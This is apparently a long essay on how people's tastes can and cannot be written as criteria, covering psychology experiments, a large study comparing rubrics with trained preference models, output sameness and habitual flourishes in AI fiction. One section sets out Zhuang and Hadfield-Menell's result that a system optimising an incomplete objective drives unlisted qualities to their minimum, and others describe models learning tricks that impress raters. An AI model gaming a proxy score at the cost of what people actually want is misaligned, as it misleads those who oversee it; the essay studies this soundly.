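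Choice blindness experiments show that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for choices they never made. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may come up with reasons for their real choices in the same way, because the two sets of explanations look so alike, but this is less certain. Someone holding a photograph she didn't choose may have forgotten the other face and just be describing the one in front of her. If she were holding the photograph she did choose, she could do the same and still give correct reasons.

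Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment and also found that people missed most of the swaps. But participants detected 80% of the swaps when a trained interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had made the choice. People may therefore have more access to their decisions than their answers to a quick "why?" suggest. However, interviewing people at such length about each choice is an expensive way to collect feedback.

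### Describing a taste can blur the memory of it

Customers often describe what they liked in one draft so that they can recognise it in another. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. After watching a video of a bank robber, people who wrote a description of him were worse at picking him out of a line-up than people who did something else. The researchers named the effect verbal overshadowing.

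Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested whether describing a wine makes it harder to recognise later. They expected this effect mainly in people whose palates were better than their vocabularies. Their 107 participants included novices, trained experts and an intermediate group who drank red wine about seven times a month but had little or no formal training. Everyone tasted a red wine, spent four minutes either describing it or solving a crossword, and then tried to recognise it among four wines.

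As Melcher and Schooler predicted, describing the wine impaired recognition only in the middle group. Experts did equally well whether or not they described it, and novices if anything did slightly better after describing it. Among people who did the crossword, frequent wine drinkers were better at recognising the wine. Among those who wrote a description, scores on a short wine quiz predicted recognition better than how often they drank wine. They infer that describing a taste makes people rely on their words for it, which hurts those who can taste more than they can describe.

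This result is fragile. The harm appeared on the first of two trials and vanished on the second. According to The Psychologist, Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tried to replicate it with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers, and their results suggest that describing a wine may instead help people tell it from others. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) compared 24 experts with 24 novices and found that experts remembered wines better, but that how well they named smells was unrelated to how well they remembered them. So a better vocabulary may not be what protects an expert's memory.

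The effect on faces has replicated better, though it depends on timing. In 2014 many laboratories jointly repeated the robbery experiment. When people described the robber shortly before seeing the line-up, correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points, compared with roughly 25 in the original. When they described him straight after the video and waited 20 minutes before the line-up, the drop was only about 4 points. Schooler (2014), commenting on the project, called the effect "sometimes difficult to replicate". These experiments also test recognition rather than liking, and someone may remember a wine badly and still know whether she likes it.

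### Preferences that people form while answering

All these experiments seem to assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it, and that the trouble lies in reporting or preserving it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic questioned that assumption. In 1971 they offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
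- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The two bets in each pair are worth almost the same on average. Many students said they would rather play the safe bet, but when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If people had one fixed value in mind for each bet, and both answers reflected it, they would put the higher price on the bet they preferred.

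Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two questions lead people to think differently. People who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose between bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people construct at least some of their preferences as they answer, and the form of the question influences the result.

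The finding is robust. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it in a Las Vegas casino with gamblers playing for their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it in 1979, and found it again even after controlling for the explanations economists favoured.

It is less clear how much of preference people construct in this way. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely and colleagues had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding on wine and other goods. Students with high digits bid far more than students with low ones, so the prices were largely arbitrary, but nearly all the students ranked two wines in the same order, bidding more for the better one. Later attempts to repeat the experiment found much weaker effects of the digits. The poster study also counts against the idea that preferences are purely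 constructed. Students who gave reasons were less satisfied weeks later, which would be hard to explain if they had built their preferences from nothing when they chose. They seem to have gone back to a usual way of seeing pictures.

The ghost-story customer probably has preferences of both kinds. Even before she saw any drafts, she didn't want gore, and she would have said so however she was asked. But she might have no preference between narrators who complain about rent and narrators who complain about neighbours until she tried to form one. Scoring drafts out of 100 could then give a different order from choosing between them, and neither order would reflect a preference she already had.

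### The chick sexers' secret

A judgement can have an explanation even when the person making it can't give one. Poultry farmers want to know the sex of chicks on the day they hatch, when males and females look almost identical. Professional chick sexers can sort about a thousand an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each chick's genital area for less than half a second. The skill was said to take years to master, and it became a common example of knowledge that nobody could put into words.

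In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tried to put into words how experts tell male chicks from female ones. They consulted a man who had sexed chicks for about fifty years, and used his judgements of photographs to work out where to look and what to look for. The difference was mostly in the shape of a small bulge at a particular spot, which is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They explained this in a short set of written instructions with diagrams.

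People with no experience then judged 18 photographs, including some rare and difficult cases. Before reading the instruction, they were right 60.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards they were right 84% of the time, about as often as a group of professionals who judged the same pictures. They also began to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did, which suggests that the instruction captured much of what the professionals used.

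A few sentences of instruction conveyed most of what people had thought inexpressible, which was how to tell male chicks from female ones. Novices who had learned from photographs would still need to practise handling a live chick and seeing the spot in half a second. But the knowledge had merely gone unstated until an outsider with a method put it into words. The same may be true of a good deal of taste. If an editor says that she just knows when a paragraph works, that tells us little about whether a rule exists until somebody has seriously looked for one.

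Chick sexing was unusually easy to reduce to a rule, though, because the rule mainly needed a single feature, which indicated sex consistently in nearly every chick. Sibley's examples suggest that aesthetic features are seldom so consistent, since the metre that strengthens one poem can deaden another. Biederman and Shiffrar could also check their rule against the chicks' actual sex, which becomes clear as they grow, but a rule about understatement can be checked only against more judgements.

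### Asking people to explain their choices

People who give feedback to an AI system should choose first and explain afterwards. In the jam and poster studies, students wrote down their reasons before judging, which appears to have changed their judgements. An explanation given after a choice cannot change that choice, although it might influence the next one. Developers should store the choice separately and not revise it to fit the explanation, because when the two conflict, the explanation may be the less accurate one.

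Scoring against a rubric before giving an overall verdict carries a related risk. In the second experiment in *Thinking too much*, 243 students chose among college courses, and some were first asked to evaluate every attribute of every course. Their choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who were not asked to do this. Wilson and Schooler think considering so many attributes moderated the students' judgements, so that they saw less difference between the courses. The study did not involve AI output, but a rater who scores a story on twelve criteria is doing something very similar, and may well give middling scores to a story she loved.

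Developers who write rubrics from people's comments should expect those comments to overstate whatever is easy to describe. A reader may complain that a draft is too long or has too many adjectives when something else put her off. The comments are still useful, particularly from people with training, whose preferences seem less distorted by giving reasons. It may also help to ask for reactions without explanations. A reader could mark the sentence where she began to dislike a draft, without saying why. Wilson and colleagues note that people who attend to how they feel about something, without trying to explain it, do not show the same distortion.

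When the customer does give a reason, it can be tested. Nisbett and Wilson measured the effect of the messy crib by deleting it, and a generator makes that kind of experiment easy. If she says she liked the draft for the warm kettle, the model can rewrite the paragraph without the kettle, changing as little else as possible, and she can choose between the two versions without being told which is which. One choice proves little, and people revise their criteria as they review outputs, so she may have changed her mind since giving the reason. But if she is just as happy without the kettle across ten such pairs, it probably wasn't why she liked the draft.

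A stricter test, using Biederman and Shiffrar's method, is to give the explanation to someone who lacks the skill. A stranger could read the customer's reasons and then predict which of twenty new drafts she will accept. If he predicts no better than he did before reading her reasons, he has learned nothing useful about her taste from them, however true they feel to her.

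## How much of a preference can be written as criteria

Spangher and colleagues ran a large version of this test in October 2026, with an AI model as the stranger. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields (mathematics, programming, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour) and 317 million human judgements of them. The judgements were choices that people had already made for their own reasons, such as which papers a conference accepted, which jokes forum users upvoted and which changes a program's maintainers merged into its code. The researchers sorted these into 42 prediction tasks, and their main comparisons use the 28 for which they had a model trained on the choices.

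### Three ways to predict a choice

The most explicit predictor uses only programs that compute something from the text by a fixed procedure, such as whether a code change passes its tests or whether a story's verbs become denser as it goes on. The next adds written criteria. AI models compared chosen and rejected texts and proposed criteria that might separate them, and the researchers drew others from a collection of 53,413 found in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. An AI judge then scored every text on each criterion. For stories, the most useful criteria included "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and a rhythm that holds up when read aloud. The last predictor, in effect a reward model, is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the texts and people's choices without any explanation of those choices.

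Even the programs and criteria depend partly on the choices, because a statistical model uses the choices to set the weight of each score. Someone who writes a rubric by hand has to guess the weights.

The verifiability gap is how much better programs and criteria together predict choices than programs alone do. The articulability gap is how much better the trained model predicts choices than programs and criteria together do.

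Spangher and colleagues measure prediction by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random text that people chose than to a random text that they did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor reaches 1.

One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. In predicting which stories got many upvotes, programs reach 0.609, programs and criteria 0.665, and the trained model 0.792. Since guessing already gives 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria recover is

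(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%.

Programs alone recover 37%, and it took 144 criteria to reach 57%. The AUC was 0.607 with eight criteria and had almost stopped rising by 144.

These percentages exclude anything that none of the predictors captured. Purely personal preference counts as noise here, so the results describe preferences that groups share. Criteria written for the ghost-story customer's own taste might do much better or much worse than 57%.

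### Results by field

| Which texts people chose | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained model | Share that criteria recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with many upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Research papers with many citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes that maintainers merged | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Mathematics answers with many votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
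| Jokes with many upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Mathematics answers that the asker accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| News articles that editors put on the homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

On average across 19 tasks, the criteria missed about 39% of the predictable preference in both peer review and fiction. In humour, programming, mathematics, press releases and public comments on regulations, they missed only 11% to 15%.

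Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria worked better than they expected. Two of the best criteria for jokes were misdirection and "virality/shareability", and the second helps explain this result. A judge told to look for jokes that people will share must already know what makes people share them. The AI judge can use this criterion because it was trained on a great deal of internet text, and the researchers accept that how much can be written down depends on who reads it. Programs lack that background, and in humour they recovered only about a third of what the criteria did, the lowest proportion of any field. So much of what counts as written down in humour still depends on the judge's own knowledge, as it does with "restraint" in a prompt.

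Developers often train models in mathematics and programming against automatic checks. But checks on whether formulas were correct barely predicted which answer an asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clear, complete reasoning predicted it better. Even so, criteria left a gap of 8% to 26% of the predictable preference in mathematics and 8% to 28% in programming. Correctness isn't a matter of taste, but people who accept an answer or merge a change also care whether they can follow it and whether it suits the project.

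### Editors, gatekeepers and crowds

The gap depends on both the field and who is choosing. The median gap is 0.022 AUC when experts pick a few winners from a pool, 0.044 when a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text, and 0.047 when a crowd votes. In fiction, Spangher and colleagues found no gap for the Wigleaf Top 50, an editors' selection of short stories, compared with the 43% that criteria miss for upvotes.

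On the Wigleaf list, the trained model reached only 0.593, slightly below the criteria at 0.605. Because no predictor did well, the small gap is weak evidence of how much of the editors' taste could be written down. The trained model may have missed most of that taste too. Editors do have to defend their selections, which may favour reasons they can state, but these scores don't establish that editors can state their standards and crowds cannot.

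The gap also grows with the number of people behind a choice, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to any one member. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because on the voting tasks the number of judges is the vote count, which is also the predictors' target. On the other tasks, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, the number mostly reflects whether the choice was made by one asker, a few reviewers or a crowd.

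When a group's preferences seem hard to put into words, part of the reason may be that the group contains communities that want different things. In a task based on which posts the moderators of four Reddit forums removed, criteria with one set of weights for all four forums scored only 0.606, against 0.889 for the trained model. When the researchers fitted the weights separately for each forum, the same criteria scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' standards could largely be written as criteria, but moderators of different forums disagreed about which criteria mattered. Fitting separate weights for subfields did not help in the eight other tasks where the researchers tried it, including story upvotes, so differences between communities cannot explain in general why criteria do worse than trained models.

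The share of predictable preference that criteria missed also varied by type of work. It averaged 30% for whole compositions, such as papers and stories, and 13% for contributions that answer a stated need, such as replies to a question. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it makes sense, since a judge can infer much of what an answer should do from the question.

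### How large the gap really is

Criteria that nobody has found yet could account for part of the gap. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often new ones still turn up, and Spangher and colleagues treat criteria in the same way. Suppose a share *μ* of the latest proposals are new, and the search so far has raised the AUC by *G*. The missing criteria should then be worth roughly

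*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*).

For stories, the search had gained 0.015 and 37% of the last proposals were new, which leaves about 0.009 to find (0.015 × 0.37 / 0.63).

This estimate is probably too low. The researchers also tried three rival methods for finding criteria, and on ten of thirteen tasks the rivals' criteria added more than the estimate had allowed for missing criteria. Including both those criteria and the allowance raises the figure for stories from 0.665 to 0.712, and the recovered share from 57% to 73%. Averaged over the thirteen tasks, the share that criteria miss falls from 38% to 21%. The trained model still did better than the criteria on eleven tasks and about as well on the other two. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might have supplied criteria that every automatic method missed.

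The gap would also look too large if the trained model had picked up cues unrelated to quality. The researchers listed 70 such cues for stories, including blank lines and the number of dialogue marks, and removed the part of the model's score that those cues could predict. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, which raises the criteria's share to about 70%. If both corrections apply, that share rises to nearly 90%.

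That last figure overstates how well the criteria do. The correction applies only to the trained model, and it also removes real quality that goes with a cue, as when a longer story is better because it is longer. For the same reason, Spangher and colleagues regard the corrected results as uninformative on the ten of thirteen tasks where the trained model fell to the level of the criteria or below. This defence of their method is fair, but it leaves the gaps on those ten tasks unconfirmed. After correction, the trained model is clearly ahead only for story upvotes and citations. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which cues to remove is itself a judgement about taste. Their list for stories includes short, fragmented paragraphs, which some readers may simply like.

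Timing is a more serious problem for the story result. A predictor given only the time each story appeared and its place in the thread reached 0.829, which beats the trained model. The trained model improved prediction by 0.097 over the criteria and the 70 cues, but by 0.037 once the researchers also allowed for timing. Comparing stories from similar positions in their threads reduced the gap by only about 30%. So some gap remains for stories, but it may be much smaller than 43% of the predictable preference.

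Changing the AI judge made less difference, moving the criteria's AUC by at most about 0.03. Rewriting the instructions for each judge raised it by up to 0.05 on paper acceptance, where many scores had been missing, and by very little elsewhere. With the best combination, the criteria's AUC was still 0.08 below the trained model's on paper acceptance and 0.14 below it on stories.

### What the criteria leave out

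Two further experiments suggest that at least part of what the criteria missed can be put into words. In one, an AI model described each story in 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it had received. A predictor trained on these descriptions instead of the stories scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full text, and so recovered 77% of what the criteria had missed. In a smaller run, plot summaries with all praise and blame removed worked just as well.

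A description in words can therefore keep most of the information about a particular story that is needed to predict a crowd's votes. But these descriptions only report what happens, such as a comic twist at the end, without stating a standard for judging it. The predictor still has to learn from thousands of votes which of these things readers like. This result is consistent with Sibley's claim, which was about general conditions, but it is evidence against any stronger claim that a description must lose whatever makes a work good.

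The other experiment concerns citations. A paper's standing depends partly on what else people have published, which a judge reading one abstract at a time can't see. The researchers therefore added to the criteria a crude measure of how well the most similar papers in the training data had done. This closed 46% of the gap, and the measure alone predicted citations better than all the criteria did (0.739 against 0.627 in that run). It closed none of the gap on jokes. Asking the judge directly about familiarity also failed, because it marked 99% of jokes as cheap or overused.

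Two human annotators noticed similar things in texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria. They mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty, which are easy to name but hard to define precisely enough for a judge to find.

Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, but they still call the difference a gap rather than tacit knowledge, to avoid overclaiming. The trained model may also have missed some tacit knowledge, in which case the gap understates what people leave unsaid.

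### Choosing by criteria

A difference in AUC is hard to picture, so the researchers also measured selection regret. They took 523 story prompts that had drawn both popular and unpopular replies, and used the criteria and the trained model separately to pick the best reply to each. The criteria picked a popular story 66.7% of the time and the trained model 72.8%, a regret of 6.1 percentage points. Random choice would have picked a popular story 54.2% of the time. Regret was positive on 13 of 16 tasks.

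A small articulability gap does not guarantee a small regret. For mathematics answers, the gap was much smaller when measured on askers' accepted answers than on votes, but the regret was larger (6.7 points against 4.1). Choosing a winner depends on telling the top few candidates apart, and when they are close, a slight weakness in the criteria can change which one wins.

These tests used human writing, so the researchers also had three families of models write stories for the same prompts, and mixed in the human ones. One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer who uses his powers for an unusual purpose. The story that scored highest on the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The story that came first under the trained model was a first-person confession with no dialogue, which got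 full marks for voice and none for escalation and payoff. Each story ranked about tenth out of 22 under the other method.

In the largest run, with 402 prompts, the trained model's top choice ranked 26 percentile points above average under the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked 22 points above average under the trained model. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses more unstated preference than selecting by the trained model loses stated preference. The difference is small, at about five points for stories and jokes, and did not appear for mathematics answers.

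No human judged the AI-written stories, so the experiment compares two predictors but cannot show which chose better. One result does favour the criteria. Humans wrote a quarter of the stories in those pools, and the story that ranked highest on the criteria was human-written 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the trained model's top choice. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train a generator to satisfy either predictor. They leave that experiment to later work, although an incomplete list of criteria could do the most harm there.

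### Adding up separate scores

Most rubrics score each criterion separately and then add up the scores, and some researchers blame the adding for what rubrics miss. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that a weighted sum treats the dimensions of a work as independent, even though in fiction a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which limits the tone.

A rubric that adds scores for dread and restraint can misrank paragraphs for the reader who wanted both. Her satisfaction was *d* × *r*, so a paragraph with *d* = 1 and *r* = 0 gives her nothing, while one with 0.45 of each gives her about 0.2. But the first scores 1 on the rubric and the second scores 0.9. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a paragraph with only the more heavily weighted quality will always outscore the balanced one.

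Adding up scores for separate qualities assumes that an extra point of dread is worth the same however much restraint a story has. This is often false, so Zou and Xu's objection to sums holds in principle, though their experiments test a fine-tuning method and not this argument. They describe the hidden assumption as statistical independence, which is not quite right, because a sum can be the correct way to combine two qualities even if they always rise and fall together.

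Spangher and colleagues in effect tested this by letting the criteria interact when they fitted the weights. On the three tasks where they tried this most thoroughly, interactions between pairs of criteria raised the AUC by at most 0.002. More complicated combinations added nothing, and for stories they made prediction worse. So the weighted sum doesn't seem to be the main reason that criteria fall short. Perhaps the scores already reflect the interactions, since the judge reads the whole story before deciding whether, for example, "micro-tension" keeps the pages turning. A weighted sum of narrower criteria might lose more.

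A rubric doesn't have to add its scores together. In *QUIET* (Zou and Xu, 2026), a test in which AI models fill in the blanks of a story, an answer's score for fit is multiplied by a bonus for surprise, so an answer that doesn't fit gets zero however surprising it is. But changing how scores are combined can't fix a criterion that judges apply differently. The AI judges in *QUIET* agreed only weakly on the scores for fit, at 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and a coarser scoring scale made almost no difference.

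People have the same trouble, and they can agree on a total score while disagreeing on individual criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School students wrote six of the essays and AI models wrote 24. Agreement on the total was high, at 0.821 for the average of the three readers, where 1 is perfect, but it was 0.231 on natural Korean phrasing and 0.405 on creativity of content.

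The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' essays 53.4. Two formal criteria, spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that lead, and all three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The students scored higher on average than any of the models on natural phrasing and creative content, which were among the criteria the readers disagreed on. Listing these qualities in the rubric did not give the readers a common standard for judging them.

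The study used only six student essays, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI. They also guessed the source of each essay while scoring it, which may have affected their marks. The coarse scales for creativity and phrasing may also partly explain the low agreement. Still, the result suggests that agreement on a total score doesn't prove a rubric captures quality, since readers can agree on the total because they agree on spelling.

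### Where a rubric is enough

Even so, written criteria do well on many tasks. They recover more than 90% of the predictable preference when askers choose which answers to accept and when editors choose which articles to put on the homepage. The figure is about 95% when r/Jokes moderators choose which jokes to remove, as one would expect, because moderators enforce posted rules.

Rubrics also take little time and data to produce. In one trial, an AI model drafted and revised eight criteria for jokes in four minutes, using 80 examples. After the researchers fitted the weights, the eight criteria predicted upvotes almost as well as the researchers' own bank of 74, with an AUC of 0.678 against 0.689. The trained model did better, at 0.747, but it needed far more data.

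Anyone can read a rubric and object to it. If it gives points for a code link in a paper's abstract, a reviewer can delete that criterion. Finding the same preference in a trained model takes an investigation like the one that produced the list of 70 cues for stories, and removing it can also reduce real quality.

In some fields, criteria also held up better over time than a trained model. Spangher and colleagues retrained their model on press releases up to 2021 and tested it on those from the next two years. Its AUC was 0.066 lower than that of a model trained on all years, and lower than that of the criteria. For jokes, a model trained on posts up to 2018 lost most of its advantage over the criteria on later posts. The criteria hardly declined on either task, although the researchers had found them using data from all years. For peer review and news, the trained model kept nearly all of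 its lead.

Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap where possible, and relying on prompts and rubrics where it is small. Few people who want a ghost story have the thousands of past choices needed to measure the gap, but they can still use a rubric to reject drafts with gore or bad grammar. Once every remaining draft gets full marks, as the AI essays did for spelling, the rubric can't help them choose between them.

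## Why AI output can satisfy every instruction and still seem wrong

Drafts that all get full marks on a rubric can still share a fault, because whatever raised their scores may have lowered a quality the rubric leaves out. Stuart Russell warned of this in general terms, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved it for a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In the model, a person wants more of several qualities, all of which draw on the same limited resources. The system's objective includes only some of these qualities. If the system settles on a final result, every quality missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing quality were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a listed quality and score higher, so the result would not be final.

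Their example is a feed that recommends posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed has a score for each, which can't fall below zero. Its value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers judge the feed only on ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose it starts with 1 point for each of those two and 7 for each of the others.

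| | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score keeps rising, while the total value rises at first and then falls below where it began. Anyone who checked the feed partway would conclude the objective was good. The damage is modest here because no quality can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if a quality missing from the objective can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for it.

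In the same way, more dread in a paragraph leaves less room for restraint. But the model assumes that every quality takes up room and that the system optimises as far as it can. A quality that takes up no room, or that helps a listed one, can survive without being mentioned, which may be why AI systems often meet requirements that a prompt omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a system can keep producing value for a person if she can revise its objective at regular intervals, based on the current state. To make those revisions, she has to notice which quality has declined.

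### Raters prefer familiar text

Developers can avoid writing a list by training on people's choices, but those choices have a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues argue that people who rate AI output do the same. They write the rating of an answer *y* as

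rating = true quality + *α* × log *p*(*y*) + noise,

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer. A base model has learned to predict ordinary text but has had no training on human preferences, so a high probability means that the answer is typical. If *α* is above zero, raters give typical answers extra credit.

To estimate *α*, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. Equally correct answers may still differ in clarity, so part of the measured effect may reflect real differences in quality. The data came from general requests to an assistant, and raters of fiction might behave differently.

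Training can turn a slight bias into a large one. Among answers of equal true quality, the trained model should produce each with a probability proportional to

*p*(*y*)^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

and *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model. Suppose a base model would open a ghost story with a cold patch in the hall half the time, a creaking stair 30% of the time and a warm kettle 20% of the time, and that all three are equally good. If *γ* is 4, the trained model uses the cold patch 87% of the time, the stair 11% and the kettle 2%. The customer would then have to read about 45 drafts, on average, to reach her first kettle, instead of five. Nobody has to dislike kettles for this to happen.

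The base model's variety may still be there, so Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, these answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers requested one at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well, and sometimes better.

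### How alike the outputs are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this sameness on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the answers one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

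Answers to unrelated requests scored below 0.2, but that is a weak comparison, as Jiang and colleagues now acknowledge. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they are bound to look alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 32% of pairs that met the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. How much of it is peculiar to AI is unknown, because neither study measured how alike people's answers would be.

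The clearest evidence comes from counting answers rather than computing a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once. Time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

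A person who asks an AI for one metaphor and gets one about a river may be happy with it. She would have to ask many times, or compare results with other people, to find out that nearly everyone gets a river metaphor too.

### Fiction that impresses once

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared a short story by a new model and wrote that it was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. *They Took MY Job?* reproduces his post and the prompt, which asked for a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief. The story was all of those things, but Justis Mills, in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, thought it wasn't very good. He found "a specific literary emptiness" in it. He didn't define this but pointed to details in the hope that readers would see it too, much as Isenberg said critics do.

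The blogger Nostalgebraist got further by comparing that story with others by DeepSeek's R1. Scott Alexander, who recounts the analysis on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it the only good theory of taste. Both models filled their fiction with what Nostalgebraist, borrowing from the poet Allen Ginsberg, called the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase that immediately catches the reader's attention. In one story, a woman's shadow lies "coiled beneath the kitchen table like a serpent made of smoke". In another, absence and latency are "like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, listed the recurring types. Shadows, echoes, whispers and heartbeats recur throughout, the phrases often join something abstract to something tangible, and many sentences follow the pattern "not X but Y".

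A reader would enjoy the shadow under the table because it is unexpected, she can picture it, and it seems to mean something. Alexander thinks the effect lasts about half a second with the worst of these phrases, until the reader realises they are meaningless. Others do make sense, and his only objection is that they come every three sentences. By the tenth, the reader is no longer surprised because she can predict the construction, if not the words. She may also notice that the serpent of smoke would fit a story about divorce or the sea just as well, so it tells her little about this one.

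Alexander suspects that the models learned these tricks from raters with little training, who gave high marks to whatever impressed them. This is a guess about the companies' training methods, but it fits how such ratings usually work. A rater who sees one or two stories at a time can reward the serpent in each without seeing the repetition that makes it annoying.

Human examiners can have the same effect. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer whom people accuse of sounding like ChatGPT, and who traces his style to a forty-minute composition exam at school. Teachers taught pupils to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". The style seems to come more from what the marking rewards than from anything peculiar to AI, so people who treat it as proof of AI will accuse some innocent writers.

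Newer models seem to have kept at least some of these habits. The river results come from recent models, and *But where does taste come from?* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes an essay on taste that reached the top of Hacker News, where readers kept remarking that it sounded like AI. The essay's author agreed that their style had changed after a year of reading AI text every day, and had not noticed until the essay was published. Neither example tests the fiction of the latest models, whose favourite images may well be different. The habits are not inevitable, since fine-tuning on a single author's books was enough to make expert judges prefer AI passages to human ones.

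### Why the fault is hard to name

When a reader rejects a draft, she gives one verdict on the whole of it. Suppose a paragraph has 1,000 features that might have put her off. Each yes or no can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the one responsible would take ten verdicts, even with perfectly designed drafts and a perfectly consistent reader. If the fault lies in a combination of two features, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and finding the right one would take at least 19 verdicts. Real drafts differ in many ways at once and nobody designs them to isolate a cause, so in practice it would take many more.

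Fiction depends a good deal on how its parts combine. One striking image might improve a plain ghost story, but if there are six, the warm kettle no longer stands out because nothing around it is plain. Yet a reader who went through the draft crossing out bad sentences might not find any.

Some faults appear only across many drafts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had AI models write articles under the headlines of real ones. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person reading just one of these articles would have no reason to object to either name. Five experienced readers went through hundreds of articles, and only one of them noticed the repeated names.

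### What experienced readers can explain

In one study, five people who regularly used AI for writing read 300 articles, half of them by AI, and judged whether each was written by AI or a human. Their majority verdict was wrong only once. Four people who did not use AI for writing did about as well as guessing. The experienced readers had to explain each verdict. They mentioned vocabulary such as "crucial" and "testament" in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% (the models often listed things in threes) and originality in 24%.

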